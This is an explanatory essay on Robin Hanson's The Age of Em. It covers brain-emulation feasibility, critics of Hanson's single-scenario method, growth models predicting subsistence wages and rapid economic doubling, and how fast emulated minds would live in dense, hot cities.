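# The Age of Em: Robin Hanson's brain-emulation economy as an alternative to AI takeover

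## What is a brain emulation, and what does The Age of Em set out to do?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what the world would be like if somebody did and copies then became cheap. He calls emulations "ems"; older texts call them "uploads". In his account, ems take over nearly all paid work, and their wages fall to about the cost of the hardware they run on. The economy doubles in weeks. Most ems live in a few dense, hot cities, while biological humans live on the margins as comfortable retirees.

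The scenario is an alternative to a better-known picture of advanced AI, in which one machine outgrows everything else and takes charge. That picture ends in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency is strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would also qualify, as would an uploaded person who became superintelligent and then dominated the world, so brain emulation by itself does not determine who rules. Hanson expects a multipolar outcome, in which many advanced minds or organisations compete and none controls the rest.

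### Porting a mind

Making an em requires three technologies. Scanners must record a brain finely enough to show its cells and their connections. Scientists need a model of each type of cell, which is a rule for how the cell's state changes as signals reach it. Computers must be fast and cheap enough to run all those cell models together. Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that if the model of each small unit is good enough, then the units, connected as they were in the original brain, should respond to inputs as that brain would, even if many details differ. He compared the job to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how the program works. In this analogy, the brain's language is the behaviour of its cells, so someone could emulate a good lawyer's brain without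 understanding the larger organisation that makes that person a good lawyer.

The usual approaches to AI do not copy a brain. In 1994 Hanson had in mind programmers who would design an intelligent system from scratch, which would require them to understand intelligence well enough to write it down. Today's developers mostly train their systems, using a learning procedure that adjusts a large network until its outputs fit a body of data. Like emulation, training doesn't require much understanding of intelligence, but it does not produce an emulation of anyone, even when all the data come from one person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably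 make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

Behind the example lies a definition from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap for the field. Suppose a system has a state x(t), takes an input I and gives an output O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other. The diary model may get many outputs right, but its F is nothing like a brain's f. Sandberg and Bostrom relax the strict definition for brains because brains are probably chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original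 diverge. An em counts as an emulation if its behaviour stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Whether cell models can capture f depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following each atom in it, but they have to simulate the small scales of a turbulent fluid to get the large ones right. If the brain has scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ, a model at that level can be an emulation. If not, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that the right level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of a cell, which would require scans at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues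 still count the necessary level of biological detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

Hanson's economic analysis does not depend on whether an em would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can fill a social role, such as a job, from one that has experiences and from one that counts as a continuation of the original person. An employer needs only the first, which does not seem to Sandberg and Bostrom to require any strong metaphysical assumption.

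Progress on the three technologies has been uneven. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit-fly brains, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 in the first map of the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Large clusters of graphics processors have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with heavily simplified cells. But nobody can yet reliably work out from a scan how the cells in it behave. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a fruit-fly model whose 139,255 neurons make a simulated body walk and groom, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form a memory.

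Hanson thinks the kind of transition we get depends on which technology matures last. If cheap computers come last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scans come last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming. If cell models come last, he expects a narrow transition that takes people by surprise. He recommends speeding up research on cell models. Given the current state of the field, a surprise seems plausible.

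Much of the book rests on a further consequence of porting, which is that engineers cannot redesign a mind they have copied without understanding it. Hanson assumes that ems allow only a limited set of mind tweaks, small changes comparable to the effects of a drug, and that they otherwise keep the habits and motives of the people whose brains were scanned. He therefore thinks economics and psychology still apply to ems, though these disciplines would be much less useful for understanding a mind designed from scratch.

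### From an essay to a book

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of brain emulation to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts. They credit Ralph Merkle's 1989 technical report with the first careful analysis of how one might map a whole brain. Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wider public in *Mind Children*. Sandberg and Bostrom describe Hanson's 1994 essay as the first look at the economics of copyable minds.

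Hanson's training was unusual for the subject. His George Mason University page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He is an associate professor of economics at George Mason, and since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap, until it closed in 2024.

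In the essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson wrote that most of the future fades into a fog of possibilities because so many other changes may come first. Uploads seemed to him an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", because a sharp transition would begin on the day they became profitable to make, and one could reason about its consequences whatever came before. The "if" in the title reflected his assumption that designing AI from scratch would prove harder than copying brains. The essay already contains much of the later book, including an upload who borrows money to buy a brain and body for her copy, families of copies that act as political units, and a person about 7 millimetres tall who lives some 260 times faster than we do.

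The 2008 roadmap examined the feasibility of brain emulation, which Hanson had passed over quickly. It came out of the Oxford workshop, in which he took part, and whose organisers deliberately left social and economic effects aside. *The Age of Em* sets feasibility aside and concentrates on those effects. Oxford University Press published it in June 2016, and a revised paperback followed in June 2018 with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

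### One scenario, worked out in detail

Hanson begins by assuming that somebody can make ems cheaply. He then works out what the standard results of the relevant science imply for one area of life after another in a world with ems, and checks the answers against each other. He chooses the most likely option when there is a clear one, and the option that is simplest to analyse when several seem about equally likely or he cannot tell. For example, he assumes competitive markets and light regulation in most of the book. The result is what he calls a baseline, a single self-consistent scenario meant as the centre of a cluster of similar ones.

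A passage on rest breaks, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), is a small example of the procedure. Mental fatigue today lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores it at about 1% a minute. Workers therefore need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them. Ems emulate human brains, so the same should hold for them. Hanson therefore expects many employers to split work into tasks of about an hour, and many "spurs", copies that exist for one short task and then end or retire, to last about that long. He reasons the same way about cooling pipes, city size, law, romance and how ems will swear, a topic that gets two pages by Alexander's count.

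Hanson does not recommend the result. Asked in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) how the book differs from science fiction, he said he was only trying to describe a likely scenario, one that makes sense at a detailed level. In a blog post, *Alexander on Age of Em*, he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but less on how likely that is or how good such a civilisation would be.

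Hanson wrote that the chance of his exact scenario coming true is much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Taken at face value, these percentages imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold, if the book is useless whenever they fail. The implied chance is lower if the book also helps with some futures in which they fail. However, Hanson gives no test for "usefully informed", so it is hard to see how anyone could score the forecast afterwards.

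Alexander, the economist Bryan Caplan, the writer Calum Chace and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, reviewed the book. Hanson answered critics on his blog, for instance in *Chace on Age of Em*. Caplan reviewed it for Econlib on the day it was released and called it a new genre, "hard social science fiction".

Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* gives the closest examination of the book's method. He compares it with scenario planning, where analysts write several stories about the future to cover much of what might happen. Critics of that practice point to the conjunction fallacy, in which each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. (Thirty independent details, each 80% likely, would all come true together about once in 800 tries.) Scenario planners reply that each story is useful only as part of the set and isn't meant to be believed alone.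 Hanson can't use this reply because he offers only one story. He argues instead that a scenario close to the truth can guide action even when it is wrong in particulars. Sandberg has some sympathy with this, and suggests that forcing readers to think about a future in concrete detail makes them take it more seriously than a vague utopia or dystopia would.

The reply works only if changing one assumption does not overturn the conclusions. So Sandberg proposes varying the assumptions a little at a time to find the smallest change that would transform the outcome, for example by making lives precious or change slow. He also thinks Hanson did too little to show that emulation is plausible, which leaves the book open to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if-then ethics", that people grant an outrageous premise and then spend intellectual effort on what follows from it. Specialists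 may also dispute some of what Hanson presents as consensus, such as his generalisations about farmers and foragers.

Caplan ran a rough version of the robustness check in *Hanson's Predictions*. Hanson had said that most of his predictions would survive Caplan's main objections, and challenged him to pick five pages at random. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and reread every claim on the assumption that ems would be "robot-like" workers owned by humans. He was inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong". Five pages are a small sample, Caplan was judging his own objections, and he found several passages too vague to fault, but the pattern is still informative. The claim that productive firms would displace weak ones faster survived the change of premise, while those about clans (all the ems descended from one scanned person), personal identity and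 the ownership of wealth mostly did not.

It is unclear whether anyone can forecast a society in such detail. Hanson cites past successes, including a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener and a list of predictions for the coming century that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900. Alexander objects that most of these forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities, and that only Watkins attempted anything of comparable scope. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted cameras that send pictures across the world, but he wrongly predicted strawberries as large as apples and the extinction of all animals and insects.

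One list is weak evidence about forecasting in general, and Watkins did not derive his predictions from a stated premise as Hanson does. But Alexander notices that both argue from efficiency. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Hanson often predicts that ems will adopt an institution because it is efficient. One such institution is prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades with mixed success. He expects ems to adopt such institutions faster than people have because competition among ems would be fiercer, since the owners of a productive firm could copy its best teams whole and push weaker rivals out.

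## Why would wages fall to subsistence while the economy grows faster?

Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, but an em needs only a computer and a copy of a mind that already knows the job. Hanson concludes that em wages would fall to about the cost of the hardware, because somebody would profit from making another copy as long as a copy could earn more than that. He also concludes that total output would grow much faster than it does now, because the economy could manufacture workers. Output can grow while wages fall if the number of workers grows faster than output, leaving less for each worker.

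### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 essay, Hanson uses the example of contract lawyers to argue that wages would fall. He describes an em lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

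If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its wages and still live acceptably. She can then accept the same offer again, and so can the copy.

Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an em lawyer's hardware, energy and loan payments come to $6,000, and she thinks a copy's life is worth starting only if it also has $2,000 of comforts. At $100,000, a copy earns far more than the $8,000 it needs, so she makes many. The extra lawyers push the wage down, and she stops making copies when it reaches $8,000.

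The wage therefore depends on the competent lawyer willing to work for the least. Today a lawyer who is happy to live on $8,000 has almost no effect on what other lawyers earn, because she can sell only her own hours. An em with the same tastes can be copied enough times to staff the whole profession. Hanson expects many lawyers to lose their work even as the number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of them to be copies of one person.

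The argument also applies to trades where no em is trained. If the wage in a trade exceeds an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, lenders will finance copies who intend to learn it. Hanson lists several things that would slow this down. People learn most jobs by working beside others, which takes time. Early ems without good bodies would compete poorly for physical work, so he thinks janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. A large family of near-identical minds may also do badly in trades that depend on creativity.

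Hanson describes two points where wages could stop falling. The first is a limit of values, where no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The second is a limit of subsistence, where any further cut in living standards would make ems so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. Few people who would make productive ems would accept subsistence pay today, so wages should at first stop at the limit of values. But ems who accept low pay get copied more, and lenders will look for them, so Hanson expects wages to move towards the limit of subsistence. He expects ems to give up only what doesn't help them produce more in the long run, not to become as poor as possible.

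The fall to subsistence wages depends little on what the technology costs. Damien Broderick objected on a mailing list that cheap and expensive copying would lead to very different worlds. Hanson (1998) agreed that the cost would affect the size of the hardware and of the first em population, but he held that wages would fall to subsistence in every case, provided that the population could grow fast enough. This is right if "subsistence" means the cost of running an em, however high. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. While an em costs millions, its subsistence wage is higher than most people's pay, so most people keep their jobs. Unrestricted copying ties an em's wage to its costs, and the price of hardware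 determines when those costs are low enough for ems to displace humans.

Hanson also points out in the book that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that this would not comfort a middle-class American parent whose child was destined for such a wage, and would make the news worse. He is right that it would not comfort the parent, but the history is still relevant to whether the forecast is plausible, since it shows that populations have lived near subsistence when their numbers could grow as fast as output.

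### The growth model

The lawyer's story covers one trade and leaves out the rest of the economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998, puts machine workers into the Solow-Swan model, the standard textbook account of how labour, capital and technology produce output. The paper covers any machine that can replace a person, with ems as one example. Its production equation is

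Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output per year and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson assumes that α + β + γ is less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. One can read the shortfall as the effect of a fixed input, such as land.

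Machine workers enter through the definition of labour:

L = H + U

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines able to replace it. H and U add together, so a unit of one substitutes for a unit of the other. Ordinary computers multiply labour in the production equation instead, so having more of them makes each worker more valuable. This is how the model can fit two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages and still allow for a later period in which they lower them.

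People either consume output or invest it. A computer costs P, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker. Hanson assumes that P falls at a steady rate, here called d, and that the interest rate i is constant while growth is steady. He ignores wear and the time it takes to build things.

In a competitive market, the wage w equals labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of labour. In this model, that is αY/L. Before anyone builds machine workers, L equals H, so the wage is proportional to output per person and rises as the economy grows.

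Now consider an investor who buys a computer and rents it out. Over a year she gives up the interest she could have earned on P, and she also loses money as the computer's price falls. To break even she must earn (i + d)P. If the interest rate is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, this comes to about 40% of the purchase price each year. Nobody buys machine workers while the human wage is below this amount. But P keeps falling and wages keep rising, so eventually they meet. If the wage then exceeded (i + d)P, investors would add machine workers until it no longer did. From this point on,

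w = (i + d)P

and with i and d constant, the wage falls exactly as fast as the price of computers. This is the contract lawyer's result for a whole economy. Humans doing the same jobs get the same wage, which may drop below what a human needs to live on, though people who own capital could still grow richer.

The growth rate follows from the same conditions. Write g(X) for the growth rate of X. Taking growth rates of both sides of the production equation gives

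g(Y) = g(A) + α·g(L) + β·g(K) + γ·g(M)

Investors add ordinary capital until its marginal product equals the constant interest rate, so K grows at the same rate as output. They add computers until the marginal product of a computer equals (i + d)P, which falls at rate d, so M grows at g(Y) + d. Before machine workers appear, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Afterwards it grows like computers, at g(Y) + d. Substituting these rates gives

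before: g(Y) = [g(A) + α·g(H) + γ·d] / (1 − β − γ)

after: g(Y) = [g(A) + (α + γ)·d] / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, and technology growth of 1% a year. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.347. Before machines replace human labour, growth is (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.00693) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, growth is (0.01 + 0.0936) / 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. The numerator rises because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator shrinks because extra output can now buy extra workers, who produce more output.

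At these rates the number of workers doubles about every ten months, well ahead of output, so output per worker halves every two years.

Hanson considered a case where some jobs are still done only by humans, perhaps because customers see status in being served by a person. If these jobs keep a share of 0.05 in the production equation, out of labour's original 0.25, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The first three rows below are his, and the last two apply his equation to computer prices that fall more slowly.

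| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine labour | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a share of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Every job, but computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Every job, but computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The bottom row shows that only one of Hanson's two conclusions holds if computer prices stop falling. Wages stop falling too, but they still equal the yearly cost of the hardware, so ems still live at subsistence. Growth, however, ends up no faster than it was before machine labour in his main example. In this model the boom comes mostly from cheaper computing. Copying workers adds much less by itself because it has diminishing returns. Growth depends heavily on how strongly returns diminish. When Hanson raised all three exponents by 20%, and lowered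 technology growth to keep the same starting point, the new doubling time fell below six months.

A variant with learning by doing, in which technology improves with total past output and computers get cheaper with the total number ever made, is even more sensitive. Hanson set the strength of both effects to reproduce today's growth. If machines take over enough work to lower labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. In the main model, the same change lowers it only to 14 years. At 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. Moving 1% of the economy's income from people to machines seems very unlikely to do this. Hanson presented the variant as an illustration and kept the steadier model for his main results.

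He also relaxed the assumption that machines become able to do every job at the same moment. He ranked jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. At the border between human and machine jobs, the human wage equals the machine's yearly cost multiplied by the human advantage in that job. As the border moves, humans move to jobs where their advantage is larger. This supports their wages, which can rise for a long time even while computers get cheaper. Once the advantage stops growing, wages fall with computer prices.

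The change can still be quick. Suppose humans' advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares the process to a sea rising over uneven land. An em would be about as good as a human at most tasks, so he thinks that with cheap ems the sea would reach a wide, flat plateau, which a small further rise could flood.

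### How fast could factories copy themselves?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates how fast the economy could grow from how quickly factories can reproduce their own machines. He estimates that machine shops and factories take roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to those they contain. He adds that engineers sketched systems decades ago that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. He concludes that manufacturing could already reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months if labour were no obstacle, and that with further innovation the economy might double every year, month, week or day.

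The estimate leaves out the mines, smelters, power stations and builders that a machine shop depends on. An economy can't double unless these industries and its stock of buildings double too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since included them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. He finds that physical output could double about once a year if robots and computers did all the work and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Output grows much more slowly today partly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to run them.

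Binder's fuller calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how far each obstacle slows growth. He first assumes that labour is free, all output is reinvested, and plants run day and night as in wartime. Output then grows at 0.85 a year, doubling in about ten months. Paying for robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79. Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels lower it to 0.70, and the wait for equipment and buildings lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If people consume a realistic part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also estimate that automated industry could replicate itself about once a year with current physical technology.

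These figures, which don't rely on cheaper computers, support Hanson's claim that growth could speed up by an order of magnitude. They don't support doubling in weeks with present methods, so the book's faster figures depend on the further innovation that Hanson assumes. Binder thinks the first doubling would take several years, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few of the machine tools that a robot industry needs.

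In one of Binder's examples, a $30,000 robot runs around the clock, replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks at today's wage. That figure could easily mislead, because the wage robots can earn falls as they multiply, just as it did for the contract lawyer's copies. The payback time then lengthens until a robot is no better an investment than anything else.

### The forecast from history

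Growth this fast would be unprecedented, but Hanson thinks the growth rate has made large jumps before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of that time the estimates are in effect population figures, since income per head hardly changed. The fit Hanson preferred in a May 2000 revision has three modes of steady exponential growth. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years once its slow start is over. Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the one before it, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

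The timing is much less certain. Hanson asked when the next jump would come if the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. Comparison with hunting and farming gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote the revision. Comparison with the growth of brains gave 2072. A slightly different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson's summaries of the forecast changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he described a possible shift within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. His growth-model paper of the same year cited the historical projection for a median prediction of a shift around 2025 to a doubling time of one to two years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the data only weakly suggest a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.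 In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he again predicted a shift within a century or so, and said it would take less than five years and end with the economy doubling every month or faster.

A doubling time of one to two years means annual growth of between 41% and 100%. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025, as Hou Xintong (2026) reported for Yicai, and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At these rates, output doubles every 20 to 23 years. That the shift has not happened is only mild evidence against the method, since a median forecast leaves half of the probability for later dates.

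The preferred fit does worse on a test that doesn't depend on a new mode. In that fit, the industrial mode begins to outweigh the older one in 2020. By Hanson's formula, growth should then be the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, and should keep rising. Actual growth is well below that. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run accelerating trend, although it still argues that the history makes a radical increase possible.

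Hanson tested the model by refitting its curves to data only up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition too late. He concluded that the estimates of timing were less reliable than those of speed.

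A larger difficulty is that three growth modes provide very few jumps to generalise from. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. The early data are also poor. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built his own model of long-run growth doubted that elaborate mathematics gave more insight than informal argument. The history is a good reason not to dismiss fast growth as impossible, but it is little help in predicting dates. The case for rapid growth among ems is stronger if it rests on the economics of copying and production.

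### Laws, cartels and scarce resources

Governments could try to keep wages up by banning copies or limiting their number. In 1994, Hanson expected strong political pressure for such limits, but thought that without a world government some country would go ahead with copying anyway. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he considers a law that would allow machine minds to be created only if they were "born" with enough wealth for a life of leisure. He predicts that it would create a huge black market unless enforcement were global and draconian.

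The black market is the less convincing part of this argument. Someone can hide a file, but a workforce large enough to set wages would be hard to hide because it needs chip factories, power and cooling, and Hanson expects ems to live in dense, hot cities. The argument from competition between countries is harder to rebut. If one country's economy doubles every year while another's barely grows, the first grows about 32-fold relative to the second in five years. Binder makes the same point about robots, and notes that even if the United States and China reached an agreement, they would still have to restrain every other country. Regulation could probably delay low wages for a long time only if it held in nearly every place able to build the hardware.

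Hanson recommends taxing copies rather than forbidding them. In his model, the tax wouldn't lift ems above subsistence unless the government gave them the revenue. It would work like a rise in the price of hardware. Employers would pay more for each em and use fewer of them, and an em's income after tax would still just cover its costs.

Ems could also restrict their own numbers. A clan of copies that has paid to train its first member in a difficult skill may want to charge more than the cost of running each copy, as software firms do, so Hanson expects some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make. But competition limits the markup. A clan that does the work 10% more cheaply than its nearest rival would lose the business if it charged a markup far above 10%. Every competent clan would have to join an agreement to hold wages up across a whole trade. This is harder to sustain than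 a strike threatened by strike-breakers, because a single clan that breaks the agreement can make enough copies to replace everyone. Hanson accepts in a footnote that his argument needs enough willing ems to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high. Cartels therefore look most plausible in narrow trades where only one or two clans have the skill, or where the law punishes clans that undercut the rest.

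Scarce land and energy would slow the growth of output without raising ems' living standards. Land is a familiar reason for wages to settle at subsistence, since more and more workers compete for the same space. Ems would need far less room than people, and Hanson imagines billions of them in the volume of a skyscraper, but he expects their rents to be astronomical. An em would have to earn enough to pay that rent to survive.

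The need for energy also slows growth, but not to present rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. If solar power with batteries replaced fossil fuels, at costs expected for 2030, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about a year and a half. Minerals matter less, because mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc is a small part of the economy. Even if those mines needed ten times as much capital, the growth rate would hardly change.

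Demand for human service could change the outcome for humans, though not for ems. In the 1998 model, if human-only jobs keep a share of 0.05, the human wage is 0.05·Y/H, so it rises with output per person. The drop from the old share of 0.25 first cuts the wage by four fifths, but output per person then grows about 30% a year, and the wage returns to its old level in five or six years. By assumption, ems can't take these jobs, and their wage still follows the price of hardware. The result depends on rich people spending a steady share of their income on human company and skill as the economy grows many times larger, and nobody knows whether they would.

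Human-only tasks pose a more serious problem for the growth forecast if other production depends on them. Hanson uses a Cobb-Douglas equation, in which a 1% increase in one input always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce the other inputs have become. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out that this form rules out bottlenecks from work that only humans can do. If a product needs an hour of human attention that nothing can replace, adding millions of ems won't produce any more of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they restrain a growth explosion. Yet their history of the US economy also supports part of Hanson's reasoning. They find that, within tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the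 main benefit of automation has been to move work from people to machines, which improve faster.

Binder answers that if one task in twenty still needs a human, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and output can grow twenty-fold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. Ems should leave fewer weak links than most kinds of automation, because an accurate emulation can do any mental work that the original person could. The remaining weak links would be tasks where the customer insists on a biological human, and tasks that depend on processes no worker can speed up, such as growing a crop or following patients through a drug trial.

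## How would emulated people work, live and govern themselves?

Even an em that earns only the cost of its hardware can choose how fast to live, which no human can do. Emulating a brain means repeatedly updating a model of every cell, and many of these updates can happen at the same time, so more processors make the em run faster, as Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show. With twice as many processors, each updates half as many cells, and the em gets through a day of experience in half the time. The hardware costs twice as much to rent, but the em needs it for half as long, so a day of its work costs about the same at any speed.

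In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. This rule must fail at some point, because a stopped em still takes up memory, and at extreme speeds the processors that share one brain would spend much of their time waiting for each other's signals. Within the range, employers can match an em's speed to the job. For example, an em who steers a supertanker can be slow, while a manager has good reason to be fast.

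In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 bosses, who spend most of their time in meetings. One em running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs for about the same hardware cost, which would eliminate the meetings among those bosses. His subordinates would speed up briefly whenever they met him. Hanson concludes that em firms could be larger and better coordinated than ours. The example assumes that one em can remember and judge everything the 21 bosses did between them, which speed alone doesn't guarantee.

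### Small bodies

A person's fastest reaction takes about a tenth of a second, and so does the fastest back-and-forth swing of a human limb. Smaller limbs can swing proportionally faster, so an em running 100 times faster than a human would feel at home in a body one-hundredth as tall.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that running a brain at human speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers described by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. A body about 7 millimetres tall could then hold in its skull a brain that uses about 16 watts and runs about 260 times faster than ours, the speed that suits a body of that height.

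The em's brain would use about 16 watts, slightly less than a human brain, but a body 260 times shorter has about 68,000 times less skin to lose heat through. Hanson thought these ems would glow like Tinkerbell in air, or live underwater to keep cool. The heat also depends on how much computing a brain needs. If the cell models took a thousand times as many instructions, the same body would have to shed 16 kilowatts.

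The book's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and a physical body suited to that speed would be 2 millimetres tall. Few ems would need a physical body, though. In the 2012 talk, Hanson guessed that about 80% of their work would be office work at virtual desks, where a fast boss can look as tall as anyone else.

### Crowded, hot cities

To an em running at a thousand times human speed, an hour's flight feels like a thousand hours, or about 40 days. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a hypersonic airliner from New York to Los Angeles. An em could instead transmit its mind to hardware at its destination, though someone might copy it on the way. The easiest option is to stay put and meet in virtual reality, as long as signals arrive soon enough that nobody notices a delay.

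Light travels about 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, roughly a human's reaction time. Two humans can therefore be up to 15,000 kilometres apart and get a signal there and back within that time. For ems running k times faster, the limit is about 15,000/k kilometres, or 15 kilometres at a thousand times human speed. This formula matches the distances Hanson gave in the talk: about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometres at 256 times, and one metre at 16 million times.

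So fast ems have to live close to the people they work with. They would also find it easier than we do to live in big cities, because traffic is the main limit on city size today, and ems who meet by exchanging signals cause very little of it. Hanson therefore expects most of them to live in a few huge cities, with rents rising towards the middle. In the *Infrastructure* chapter of *The Age of Em*, he expects central buildings to rise higher, go deeper underground, and hold denser computers even where these cost more. The air inside might be toxic to humans.

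The same limit helps explain why Hanson has the typical em run at a thousand times human speed. Faster ems could meet fewer colleagues without a delay, and slower ems' jobs would change before their careers ended. Hanson reasons that if the economy doubles every month, an em at that speed lives through about 83 years between doublings, roughly the length of a career.

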